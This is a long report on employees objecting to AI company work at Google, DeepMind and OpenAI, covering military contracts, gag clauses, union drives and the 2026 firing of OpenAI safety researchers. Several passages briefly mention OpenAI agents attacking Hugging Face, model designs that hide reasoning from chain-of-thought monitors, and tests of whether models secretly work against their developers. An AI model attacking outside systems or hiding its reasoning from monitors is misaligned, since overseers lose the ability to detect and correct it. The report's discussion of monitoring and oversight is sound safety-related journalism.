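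An employer can, without contradicting itself, let an engineer decline a task but punish staff who disrupt work by occupying an office. The engineer withdraws her own labour from one project, while the occupiers also interrupt colleagues who may not share their objection, and use the employer's premises to do it.

US law makes a similar distinction. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. But in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) the Supreme Court held that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its factory. To be protected, protesters also have to connect their cause to their own interests as employees, which is harder when the complaint is about a customer's conduct than when it is about pay.

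None of this would justify dismissing someone who stayed outside and only supported the protest. If the workers' account is accurate for even a few of the people dismissed, Google punished those few for their association with the sit-ins. The published statements don't establish who was in the buildings, so it remains unclear whether this happened.

In March 2024 Eddie Hatfield, an engineer at Google Cloud, interrupted the head of Google's Israeli business at a conference in New York and shouted that he refused to build technology that would power genocide or surveillance. Google dismissed him within days, giving his interference with a company-sponsored event as the reason, not his refusal. He might have kept his job if he had told his manager the same thing in private, but there is no comparable case to check this against. Microsoft similarly dismissed two employees in August 2025 after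 they took part in a sit-in at Brad Smith's office.

Objectors who expect to lose their jobs can prepare for it if they have the money. In *GBye From Zora*, a farewell letter to Google colleagues, Zora describes organising at the company on and off since Maven and realising early on that this meant being at odds with leadership. Zora also describes having enough savings not to need work immediately after being fired. Colleagues with the same convictions but no savings would be less likely to act on them.

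The dismissals did not end the dispute and may have spread it. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in 2026, first learned about Nimbus from news that Google had dismissed people for protesting it. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts. The signers again seem to have avoided punishment, but this time the letter did not change the company's policy.

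### The classified deal

Google removed its public pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

In late April 2026, hundreds of Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject classified military work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). At least 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, IBTimes UK reports. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

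A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter eventually had around a thousand signatures. Alphabet had about 190,000 employees by then, so roughly half a percent signed, about a tenth of the share in 2018. That comparison probably exaggerates how much opinion had changed. The researcher said many staff did not know about the deal, and some did not know about the letter, because Google never announced that it was negotiating.

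Layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had also weakened the staff's bargaining position, and executives had begun to hope that AI would replace some engineers. OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, so Google could say that it was doing what its competitors did. Keeping the contract in 2018 had led to a staff revolt, but Google could now point to the treatment of Anthropic to show that turning one down also had serious consequences.

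The 2018 protest was still hurting Google's standing with some Pentagon officials in 2026. The New York Times reported that March that they were reluctant to rely on the company because it had given in to its staff over Maven and might do so again.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop the deal from inside the company. Financial Express reports that he resigned in June and explained why in a July blog post. By his account, he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. He sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment from them. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google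 would not sign.

Turner's complaint is that the people with power mostly ignored him. He doesn't describe a warning, a poor rating or a demotion. When he messaged Hassabis, the worst he realistically expected was to be told to go through his manager next time. A policy against retaliation doesn't make leaders listen, and an employee who expects to be ignored has little reason to speak up even if she knows she won't be punished.

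After Google signed the deal, Turner found he could no longer do the work. He left without another job lined up and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he chose part of the financial loss. AI researchers who leave one lab usually join another, often for a large bonus, which he also gave up. When he published his account, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security.

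Dean left Google in August, the same week Hassabis handed DeepMind's daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, according to Fortune (2026). There was no public sign that Dean left because of the Pentagon deal.

### Leaving in October

Liguori had considered leaving much earlier, while on maternity leave, according to HR NEWS, but a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons introduced her to people organising a union. She stayed another year to help them, and in February 2026 she co-organised a demonstration outside the London office. She called the days of sick leave and holiday she took after the April deal a personal sick-out. She later concluded that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

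Using leave as a protest has its limits. Holiday runs out, and an employer may treat sick leave taken for that purpose as misconduct.

Liguori's last day was 20 October. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* reports that she called the job her worst work experience in a farewell letter, though she acknowledged the opportunities it had given her. She described pressure to deny who she was or keep it to her private life. According to IBTimes UK, she told the BBC that staff felt watched and unable to speak, but Google rejects the suggestion that they lack safe ways to raise concerns.

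Liguori mostly describes the difficulty of staying, which would not appear in a personnel file. Her account is also one person's experience. She says that military work is much more debated inside DeepMind than autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that many colleagues accept the argument that the West has to defend itself against Russia and China. Those colleagues presumably felt much less pressure to hide their views.

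Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had resigned earlier in the month. He objected that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its models and little ability to see that use. He had publicly criticised the company's governance while he worked there, and there is no report that Google disciplined him for it. The BBC also spoke to other DeepMind employees who had recently resigned or were about to.

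### A lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori and Kirsch both took a legal risk by explaining themselves. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Kirsch had signed it in a confidentiality agreement in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* recounts how it became public:

- In September 2026 Kirsch raised the clause with Google in a formal protected disclosure. He says nothing changed.
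- On 21 October he posted its wording online, and the BBC published Liguori's interview. Current staff then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause.
- On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave.
- On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, so that the clause no longer applies after they leave.

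Kirsch's formal disclosure had no visible result in about a month, but Google made a concession within nine days of public criticism. This is only one case, and Google may already have been revising its contracts when he posted. Google would presumably prefer staff to think the official channel works better than publicity, but a DeepMind employee who watched this happen could reasonably conclude the opposite.

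Even after the changes, new hires may not disparage the company while they work there. Existing contracts did not change in November, so people who had already signed had to rely on an executive's statement that Google would not enforce the non-disparagement term. British law already overrides such a term for protected disclosures, but not for much other criticism, such as the opinion that a lawful military contract is wrong.

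A clause like this can deter criticism even if nobody enforces it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one employee doubted it was enforceable and thought its purpose was to intimidate. The clause can also limit what anyone learns about how objectors are treated. Former employees are best placed to describe a dull assignment or an unfair rating, since they no longer have a manager to fear, but the clause barred them from ever criticising the company.

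By 1 December Google was considering amending the old contracts as well, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The article draws mainly on Liguori and two union supporters.

### The demand for a right to refuse

In May 2026, people organising at DeepMind asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as representatives of its London staff. They demanded an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, Beatrice Nolan reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). They also wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge it had removed in 2025, and set up an independent ethics body.

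The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts support for seeking recognition at 98%. Google said at the time that there had been no vote to unionise. Both can be right, because the 98% came from a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, not of the whole staff. Without the number of voters, the percentage is weak evidence of support across the office. If 100 members had voted, for example, the 98 supporters would have been less than a tenth of the roughly 1,000 people the unions hoped to represent.

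Google turned down the request on 19 May. A spokesperson said the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but would meet the unions through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). This response opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. If talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union (Reuters, 2026).

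When a union wins recognition through the statutory route, British law requires the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over a right to refuse a project. According to Steinhorn, Google's legal argument is now that staff may bargain over terms like pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The unions could therefore win recognition and still be unable to make Google negotiate over a right to refuse. Google could still agree to discuss it, and might if enough people who are hard to replace threatened to leave.

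Staff could also apply pressure by striking, and the campaign has talked of "research strikes" in which they would stop work on products such as Gemini. British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike against the Pentagon contract itself could count as a political protest and fail that test. A strike for the right to decline certain tasks looks more like an ordinary dispute about the job, which is one practical reason to demand an individual right even if most organisers' goal is to end the contract.

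Executives have usually answered such demands by arguing that their companies should keep working with the military. In 2018 Greene assured staff that Maven's technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, and Google kept seeking other military work after it gave up the contract. Smith went further, arguing that the people who defend the country should have its best technology and that a company that leaves the market loses its say in how the military uses AI. Maven's later history gives this argument some support, because the programme went on without Google, and the software company Palantir now sells a Maven system that helps military staff identify potential targets.

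The petitioners replied to Greene that once Google had delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with the tasks she had ruled out. Turner replied in 2026 that engagement had achieved very little. Google stayed engaged, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons does not bind the Pentagon. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal checks have some effect. But on the largest decision of the year, Google's engagement does not seem to have secured any enforceable limit.

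A company can sell to the Pentagon and still excuse employees who object, so an individual right to refuse does not depend on settling this argument. Smith consistently held both positions, offering transfers in the same post in which he defended military sales. Defining what employees may refuse is difficult in practice because Gemini is a general-purpose model, and someone who improves its reasoning improves it for every customer, including the military. If employees could decline only purely military projects, little would change for most of DeepMind's objectors. Extending the right to anything the military might use would cover nearly everyone who works on Gemini, and no employer would agree to that.

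The right would be most useful for specific tasks between those extremes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. An engineer asked to do this could decline and keep improving Gemini for everyone else, much as the nine engineers in 2018 declined to build the air gap. Few people would receive such a request, but those who did would probably face a lot of pressure to agree.

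Google has a reason to resist even this narrow version, because a small team could block the contract if all its members declined. A rule could deal with this by letting the company set a notice period or hire someone willing to do the work, while guaranteeing that the objectors keep their jobs. Guaranteeing that their next projects would be as good would be much harder.

In November Google gave a third union, Prospect, access to about 7,000 of its British employees under new employment law. The agreement does not cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. At the start of December about 1,200 DeepMind staff in London were still waiting to vote on union recognition. A simple majority of those voting would be enough to win it, and the organisers hoped more than half the office would take part.

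## Raising safety concerns at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned. Google's researchers later protested against a similar lifetime ban on criticism, which carried a much smaller penalty. OpenAI's agreement also forbade people from revealing that it existed, so prospective employees had little chance of hearing about it.

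### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

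Vox obtained the agreements and published them in May. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them either. Under those terms, Kokotajlo could keep his equity and still criticise OpenAI.

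If Altman was right that OpenAI never used the clause, then people who refused to sign lost no equity. But nobody leaving in 2023 could have known that, and the fear of losing equity was enough to make most people sign. AIWI cites a post on the forum LessWrong, according to which these terms bound more than 500 former employees, with only five publicly confirmed as released. OpenAI may have released many more without public confirmation.

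### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, the same month Kokotajlo left. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relays a report that, after an internal investigation, the company had accused them of leaking, though it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

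Aschenbrenner gave his account that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. The alleged leak was a separate document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything he thought sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

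He also said OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo. A spokesperson denied this to The New York Times, saying the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI could legitimately treat his sending a document outside the company as a breach, but his earlier concern affected how severely it punished him. An outsider could test this only by finding out what happened to someone who had shared a similar document without first annoying the leadership. No such comparison is public.

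Other staff shared Aschenbrenner's worry about security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter who say employees had been raising security concerns, including with the board, since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. It is not known whether the company penalised any of these other employees, so Aschenbrenner's case may not be typical.

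He may also have stood out because he appears not to have signed a staff letter supporting Altman. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 95% of staff signed the letter, which demanded that the board reinstate him and then resign. Transformer lists eight people known for their safety concerns who had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, and four of them, including Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed. If signing had nothing to do with leaving, you would expect fewer than one of the eight not to have signed. But the same doubts about the company could have led someone both to withhold their signature and to leave, and at least two of the four resigned. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for not signing, although a manager could easily have used a missing name to judge loyalty.

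Another of the four, Jan Leike, had co-led the superalignment team. When he resigned, he complained that the team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Depriving a team of computing power does informal harm to everyone on it, including those who haven't objected to anything.

The best-known leavers have continued their careers. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that was managing more than $1 billion by 2025, and Izmailov joined Anthropic. Outcomes varied more among the six named whistleblowers at AI and other technology companies in AIWI's study. Three had founded organisations, but Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, was still unemployed after winning two legal cases and about £10,000.

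### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 a group of 13 current and former AI lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter known as *A Right to Warn*. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes it as a call for staff to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to:

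- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using people's equity to punish such criticism
- give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
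- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to the company about the agreements and its safety testing. Staff had worried that OpenAI was rushing tests of GPT-4o, its new model, to meet a May release date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

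OpenAI largely granted the request about exit agreements. In August Altman said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. In October it published the first version of its Raising Concerns Policy, which gave staff an anonymous internal reporting line and confirmed that they could go to regulators.

OpenAI did not give staff a general right to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, nor did it agree to tolerate staff releasing confidential information as a last resort. A researcher could now criticise OpenAI after leaving without losing her equity. But if she wanted an outside expert's opinion while she still worked there, she had to judge for herself how much she could say.

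### Three researchers and a model's reasoning

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the end of September or on 1 October 2026. By the evening of 1 October, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) had reported a campaigner's criticism of the decision.

All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak and Balesni had co-led an influential 2025 paper on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, and Wang had co-written it. A chain of thought is the working a reasoning model writes out before it answers. People can read it to check whether the model is doing something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's researchers used it to work out how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

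But models don't have to write their reasoning down. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while recording fewer of the steps. The Wall Street Journal reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs, and that Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

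He also sent Greenblatt a version with the company's secrets removed. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Aschenbrenner had described doing much the same in 2024, but he did not claim that OpenAI had authorised it.

In a separate disagreement, Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

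Wang campaigned publicly about the speed of AI development. According to the letter the three sent after their dismissal, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can keep up. In July, more than a thousand staff across the industry signed an open letter calling for pacing.

The company's leaders accepted much of this. Pachocki said publicly that he worried about an industry race towards models that nobody could monitor, and Altman endorsed pacing in September. OpenAI therefore probably did not dismiss anyone merely for holding these opinions. But an executive gives up very little by agreeing that models should stay readable, whereas a binding agreement between companies could mean giving up a more powerful design. Even executives who shared the worry might not welcome someone who pressed for such an agreement.

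### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting confused. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak, and its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others.

The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny being its source.

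An employee can refuse a request like this, but an at-will employee could easily lose her job for refusing. A personal phone may also hold messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a journalist, and much that has nothing to do with work. Even if investigators look only at the chats they asked for, a colleague who hears about the request may avoid such conversations altogether.

About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express. These are the reasons each says the company gave:

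| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including contact through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and never shared the company's intellectual property |
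| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI also cited their use of disappearing messages. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved Signal but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it presumably objected to something Wang did with it.

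OpenAI's general explanation is that the three breached its trust over sensitive information. It told the US public radio network NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said it tolerates "good-faith mistakes" and does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. If that is true, OpenAI must believe either that Wang's account of the email is incomplete or that she did something else as well.

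### What the two accounts leave open

Both sides agree that the three had raised safety concerns, that an investigation came before their dismissals, and that Signal played some part in the dismissals. They disagree over whether anyone mishandled confidential information and whether the company had approved the researchers' contacts with outsiders. The researchers say in their letter that they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI says they acted outside established procedures.

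These claims could both be true. Permission to talk to someone may not cover everything said or the app used. Balesni could have had approval to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and still have broken a rule by using Signal. That would be a real breach, but a fairly small one, and it would not explain why the company spoke of a significant loss of trust.

The disappearing messages make the question harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researcher can show whether a message that has gone contained a secret. The setting looks less suspicious the more people use it. If Korbak is right that it is normal throughout Silicon Valley, OpenAI could find it on the phones of many staff who had leaked nothing.

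In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Rob Wiblin calls the reasons weak and treats the differences between them as a sign that OpenAI was hiding its real motive. He also notes that the company later mentioned a bigger breach without saying what it was. That vagueness counts against OpenAI. The differences are weaker evidence, because an investigation that starts with a leak can easily turn up an unapproved app on one person's phone and a misread email in another's inbox.

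Safety researchers could also suffer most even if OpenAI had no wish to punish them. The investigators suspected Greenblatt, so they questioned people who knew him, mostly those working on safety with outsiders. If half of all staff had broken some rule on handling information, a close look at any one employee would have an even chance of finding a breach. The company would then dismiss safety researchers for offences that were just as common among people it never investigated.

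Three facts would help to settle the dispute:

- what the additional breach of trust was
- what happened to the other staff whom the investigators called in
- whether OpenAI had previously dismissed people for similar use of Signal or of someone else's inbox.

OpenAI probably knows all three, but it has legitimate reasons not to publish them, including the privacy of the people involved and the risk of a lawsuit. The researchers say they never received a written explanation themselves. Privacy wouldn't explain that, though a cautious lawyer might have advised against giving them one.

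### How staff learn where the line is

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy encourages staff to speak up and also counts using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee who read it before October would not have known how seriously the company took the rule on channels, especially if her colleagues broke it every day. The dismissals showed that breaking the rule could contribute to losing her job, but not how much it had mattered in those cases.

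The researchers say they acted within OpenAI's working norms at the time. Even if they did, the company was entitled to enforce its written rule. But when most people ignore a rule, managers can choose whom to enforce it against, and staff have to guess how they choose. The safest course for staff is to avoid whatever the dismissed people were known for, and these three were known for safety advocacy and working with auditors.

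Suppose a researcher could have ten conversations with an outside auditor, and OpenAI would object to two of them. If she knows which two, she can skip those and have the other eight. If she knows only that two of the ten could get her fired, each conversation has a 20% chance of being one of them, and she will probably have none. That prevents eight conversations OpenAI would not have objected to, some of which might have uncovered a serious problem.

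OpenAI could reduce the damage without revealing anything about the case. For example, it could publish a list of approved apps and outside contacts, and promise not to discipline anyone for a conversation cleared in writing. The researchers asked for clear rules of roughly this kind in their letter. The rules might well be strict, but staff would no longer have to infer them from who had lost their jobs.

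### Whether staff have gone quiet

The evidence of a chilling effect is mostly second-hand. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is more specific than the statement in the letter, but he is in dispute with the company. Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry publicly criticised the dismissals, and Mishkin predicted a chilling effect on dissent. Both know OpenAI well, but they left before the dismissals and can't observe how staff behave there now.

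The blogger thezvi, who collected these reactions, noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Their silence may be the best public evidence of fear, because OpenAI's researchers had been unusually outspoken before. While working there, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Staff might also keep quiet about a personnel dispute because they don't know the facts, or because they think the company was right.

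Events after the 2024 dismissals suggest that the fear of speaking out doesn't always last. In 2024, no current OpenAI employee signed *A Right to Warn* by name. About two years after Aschenbrenner lost his job, 1,386 people signed the open letter on pacing, and Wang guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading labs. This comparison is only rough evidence, because the pacing letter covered the whole industry and asked the US government to act, which is less risky than accusing your own employer.

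Fear may also lead staff to raise concerns anonymously through journalists. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies did this, six of them involving OpenAI. In one, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had access to the information. These cases all predate the October dismissals, so they are not evidence of the dismissals' effect. But if talking to an approved auditor now seems dangerous, some staff may talk anonymously to a reporter instead, and OpenAI would have much less control over what they revealed.

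OpenAI has better evidence than anyone outside the company. It could compare the numbers of named and anonymous concerns staff raised in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after. A sharp fall in named reports would support the researchers' claim, particularly if anonymous reports rose. OpenAI has said that fierce debates about safety happen there every day, but it has not published figures like these.

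### Outside assessors and a letter from Congress

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had publicly promised to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why they were still negotiating given Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

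After its pilot with METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. Both projects are useful, and the assessors will see unpublished material. But METR had proposed a broader survey, and nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

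The agreements also restrict how employees can raise concerns with the assessors. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

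An engineer worried about her manager's decision therefore can't discuss it privately with Apollo first. At Anthropic, where staff may share most information with METR's team, she probably could. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The approved list gives staff a clear rule, which they lacked in September, but the rule is restrictive. Korbak concluded that OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise.

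On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to know what the three researchers shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and want Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

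OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and there is no public sign that the three have sued or filed a formal complaint. As safety researchers, they are probably among the employees California's SB 53 protects. But when a concern doesn't involve a breach of SB 53, the law protects only reports of a specific and substantial danger, and it is less clear that a warning about unreadable models qualifies.

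The House Democrats were in the minority when they wrote, so OpenAI could ignore them. Their party gains subpoena power on 3 January 2027, when it takes control of both chambers, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A committee could then demand the records of the leak inquiry, including any that show how OpenAI treated the other people it questioned.

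## What AI workers say about objecting at work

Most objections never lead to a dismissal or a news story. Researchers have found some of these cases by asking software and AI workers about them. Their studies rely largely on volunteers and on what they remember or fear, so the studies are much better evidence of how objecting can go wrong than of how often it does.

### What engineers did about their objections

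For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what they did next. In the summer of 2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them also gave interviews. Military uses were the most common worry, followed by privacy. The researchers recruited mainly online, through Twitter and programming forums, and people who had concerns to report were probably more likely to respond. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time, so the results may not apply to Google or OpenAI.

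Many respondents had refused a task, in very different ways. One worked for a company that let all employees opt out of software projects involving military use. A few others asked for a different project. One of them said this was easier because he was senior and had many other projects to choose from.

Some people refused without telling anyone. An engineer whose employer wanted a way around spam filters deliberately built one that worked badly, and another respondent only pretended to finish the task. They avoided a confrontation, but a manager who saw the results might well have blamed laziness or incompetence. Their employers also learned nothing about their objections. Even an employer with no sympathy for objectors might prefer to let staff refuse openly, because it would then know which work wasn't getting done.

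The survey also describes an engineer on hospital software who thought a rushed update could endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wasn't going to do the update. Management then reconsidered whether it was necessary.

Another engineer raised two concerns and got opposite reactions. He reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes shortly after several high-profile crane accidents, and his employer launched a big investigation and found the mistake. On another project, he warned that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny some people flood insurance, and proposed that the software flag borderline addresses for a further check. The client cut him off, and he quit after his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

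The difference was whether the people in charge wanted to hear about the problem. After the accidents, everyone was already anxious about crane simulations, so his report helped them, whereas the insurance client just wanted the feature. His commitment is an unlikely explanation, since he was the same person doing much the same thing both times.

Objecting to a company's whole business seemed even harder. An engineer at a payday lender felt that nobody could really tell the founders to shut the company down, because they would just let him leave.

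Turning down work or quitting had mixed results. One engineer turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept and do the job badly. But one contractor heard after quitting that the client had cancelled the project. Another believed that his project could not continue without him because nobody else there could program well enough. Being hard to replace helps, as it did for the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018.

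Some of the harm came before anyone could retaliate. The engineer who raised the crane and insurance problems was once so distressed by what an employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after a failed attempt to raise a concern. A policy against retaliation wouldn't have helped with most of this. A colleague who shared the worry might have, and one interviewee used the staff directory to find like-minded people and started a reading group.

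### Being known as negative

In AI teams, a few remarks from colleagues can discourage objections. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied "license to critique", roughly how free people feel to criticise their team's work. They recruited 12 people from three corporate teams that had discussed AI ethics before, and four activists for comparison. Each group spent 90 minutes playing a card game about how AI products could go wrong. All but one participant then gave an individual interview about how the game differed from discussions at work.

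The game let teams get around company secrecy by talking about invented products. It also let people speak unusually freely. One participant found it more comfortable than work because nothing discussed there would affect next month's pay. Another said she would not have brought up worker exploitation or the surveillance software on company laptops if managers had been in the room.

One woman had been told at work that she was too negative, and someone close to her had said she complained a lot. She was now trying to be a team player and saving her disagreements for the things she cared about most. She didn't describe losing pay or a project, but the criticism changed her behaviour, and her manager might see the change as an improvement.

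She may sometimes have been too negative. A colleague who objects to everything is tiring, and managers have to be able to say so. But if she now raises only half of her concerns, her team is relying on her to guess correctly which ones matter.

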